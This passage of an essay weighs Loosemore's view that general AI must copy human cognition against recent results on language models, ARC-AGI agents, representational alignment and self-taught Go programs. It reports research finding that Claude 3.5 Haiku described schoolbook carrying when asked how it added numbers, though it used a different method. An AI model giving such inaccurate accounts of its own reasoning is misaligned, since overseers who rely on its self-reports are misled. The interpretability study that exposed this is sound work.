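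Mollick then asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless. After he complained, it produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also interpreted the rhythms of poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. Each problem took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out, but the model had noticed none of them itself. He admits that he can't always tell whether the fault lies in the model's judgment, his instructions or a difference in taste.

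Mollick describes unevenness within a single model that can program, plan a business and write about poetry, whereas Loosemore expected separate projects that nobody could combine.

### General ability without a theory of thinking

Loosemore does not seem to have published any comment on deep learning or language models, so others must work out what these results mean for his thesis. The results could be read as refuting it, since developers achieved broad ability without first finding out how people think.

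His forecast has failed. Most of the abilities came from training one network, so developers did not build a program for each ability and then struggle to connect them. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 also controls robots better than earlier models did, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for, and took 30 hours to write a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on paid projects took about thirteen months, which doesn't look like the gradual stall he predicted for systems of the wrong design.

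Systems that took more from cognitive science have not done as well. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network, using principles of cognitive science and a theory of how separate mental processes share information. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The best entry in the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. The comparison is a little unfair to Case and Danger because their program uses only 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Their program is also a sketch based on a few principles, whereas Loosemore had in mind a detailed copy of human thinking, so its score is weak evidence of how such a copy would perform.

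The results don't refute two parts of his argument. They don't show that intelligence can do without opaque mechanisms, because nobody can explain most of what goes on inside these networks. They also don't test the condition he cared about most, a system that runs on its own for a lifetime and keeps learning. Developers usually train a network under supervision, test it, and stop changing its parameters before they release it. If the learning process would eventually have drifted into disorder, they stop it long before then, and they replace the model a few months later.

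After training, a model can still learn by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that record a game's confirmed rules, the hypotheses they have ruled out and useful code. They consult these files later, while the network itself stays the same. This is enough to learn a new game, but it is unknown whether it would be enough to learn a profession. Sutton, for one, wants agents that continually update themselves.

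### Large experiments on simple units

On a more favourable reading, Loosemore was half right. He wanted AI to become an experimental science, and the successful systems came from very large experiments on networks of simple units whose final arrangement nobody designed. Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, calls the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but complains that scientists know little about how it works, which makes its abilities and reliability hard to judge. Engineers would not have this problem if they had derived the system from principles.

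In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs separately, and another agent then inspects and revises their answers. Their 176-billion-parameter language model was too large for the contest's hardware, so he removed some of its experts and stored the rest with only three bits per parameter, which allows eight different values. He then trained the smaller version to imitate the original. His best entries scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. He attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

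This resembles the experimental work Loosemore called for, but most of the parts Frieder added have an obvious purpose. A second agent checks answers for errors, and files store information the agents would otherwise lose. His system places a trained network that nobody fully understands inside a structure that is easy to understand. After some retraining, the network also still worked without some of its parts and most of its numerical precision. That would be surprising if its abilities depended on an exact balance among all its mechanisms.

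The experiments also differ from Loosemore's in their starting point. Researchers kept his method of comparing designs, but they chose designs that ran fast and trained well rather than ones that resembled the human mind, and they used gradient descent to find the mechanisms. Starting from the human mind was supposed to make his method feasible.

Reliance on experiment is also weak evidence for his theory by itself, because engineers tested aeroplanes extensively too and did not have to conclude that the parts were impossible to explain. The better evidence is still that researchers can explain so little of these networks.

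### Copying people through what they wrote

Developers may have copied human cognition without meaning to. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, almost all written by people, that records what people know and often how they reason. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide last updated in February 2026, sorts AGI projects by what they reproduce: the brain's structure, human behaviour, the ability to solve problems, cognitive functions such as memory, or general principles of rationality. He classes ChatGPT with the projects that reproduce human behaviour. He warns that the best way to reach one of these goals is usually not a good way to reach the others.

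If training on text reproduced both human behaviour and the mechanisms behind it, language models would be the human-like systems that Loosemore recommended, and their success would support his view. Researchers have looked for similarities between the mechanisms in language models and those in people.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Changde Du and colleagues (2025) gave models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They collected 4.7 million of these judgments about 1,854 objects and found 66 dimensions that account for the judgments. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. The objects fell into groups much like those that people's judgments produce, and the dimensions helped predict activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

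Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of task in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, but studied a network trained only to label photographs. People judged objects mainly by what they are and what they are for. The network relied much more on how they look, and even dimensions that seemed to match human ones responded to different things. The contrast suggests that language is one source of the resemblance Du and colleagues found, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

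Two systems may also agree because they have learned about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks become more alike as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Huh and colleagues tested this with captioned pictures, checking whether the pictures that a vision model treats as similar have captions that a language model treats as similar. The match was closer for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong or weak agreement. Some of the vision models had learned from images alone, so this convergence does not depend on copying people.

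Systems with similar representations can also use very different methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three language models represent a number partly as positions on several circles. On a circle that repeats every ten, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The model therefore gets the last digit of 6 + 9 by rotation, without carrying anything.

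People are slower at sums that need a carry, which suggests that they do carry. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it used two separate paths. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from human text, but had learned a different method of adding during training.

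The resemblance is closer when models reason in writing. Zeng and colleagues had models play the ARC-AGI-3 games "like physicists", by writing each game's rules as a program, testing its predictions and using it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the network. By September, GPT-6 Astra was describing games in logical rules and a shorthand of its own without being given such a procedure. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated. Fodor and Pylyshyn might also have seen support for their view, although the symbols appeared in the output of a trained network, not in a system designed to be symbolic.

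Training on text therefore seems to have copied people's knowledge, many of their categories and some of the reasoning they write down. There is much weaker evidence that it copied the underlying mechanisms, which Loosemore's advice concerned, and the way the models add numbers is evidence against it.

### Learning without human examples

Systems that learn without human examples can play Go very well, which is evidence against the view that AI must copy people through text. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules and let it play against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

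A similar network trained on the moves of expert Go players was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in strength within a day. The self-taught program rediscovered many human opening patterns and later preferred some that people hadn't used. It was slow to learn ladders, simple chases across the board that beginners are taught early. So a system can learn some of what people know in a different order, and perform better because it doesn't imitate them.

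An AI system built without copying human cognition can also have gaps that people don't. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly from games against itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing it. Amateurs can see the danger, and can learn the method well enough to beat KataGo themselves. KataGo's games against champions would not have revealed this weakness.

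Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. General intelligence has no equivalent, and the broadly capable systems all began with human text. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025 as learning to reason without human demonstrations, was already a language model before that training began. DeepSeek then rewarded it for correct final answers without giving it worked solutions. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning became hard to read, partly because it mixed languages. When DeepSeek later rewarded a model for keeping to one language, its reasoning became easier to follow but its performance fell slightly.

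The starting score matters because rewards are useful only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.844^16, or about 93%. A network with random parameters is so unlikely to produce a correct solution that it would almost never receive a reward, as with the combination lock. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that the starting model matters in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their reward-trained models did better on the first attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems, so much of what looked like new ability was already present in the original models at a low probability.

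Loosemore wanted a human-like design so that the search would start near something that works. Human writing partly serves this purpose by supplying examples of what human minds produce, and using it does not require knowing how those minds are built.
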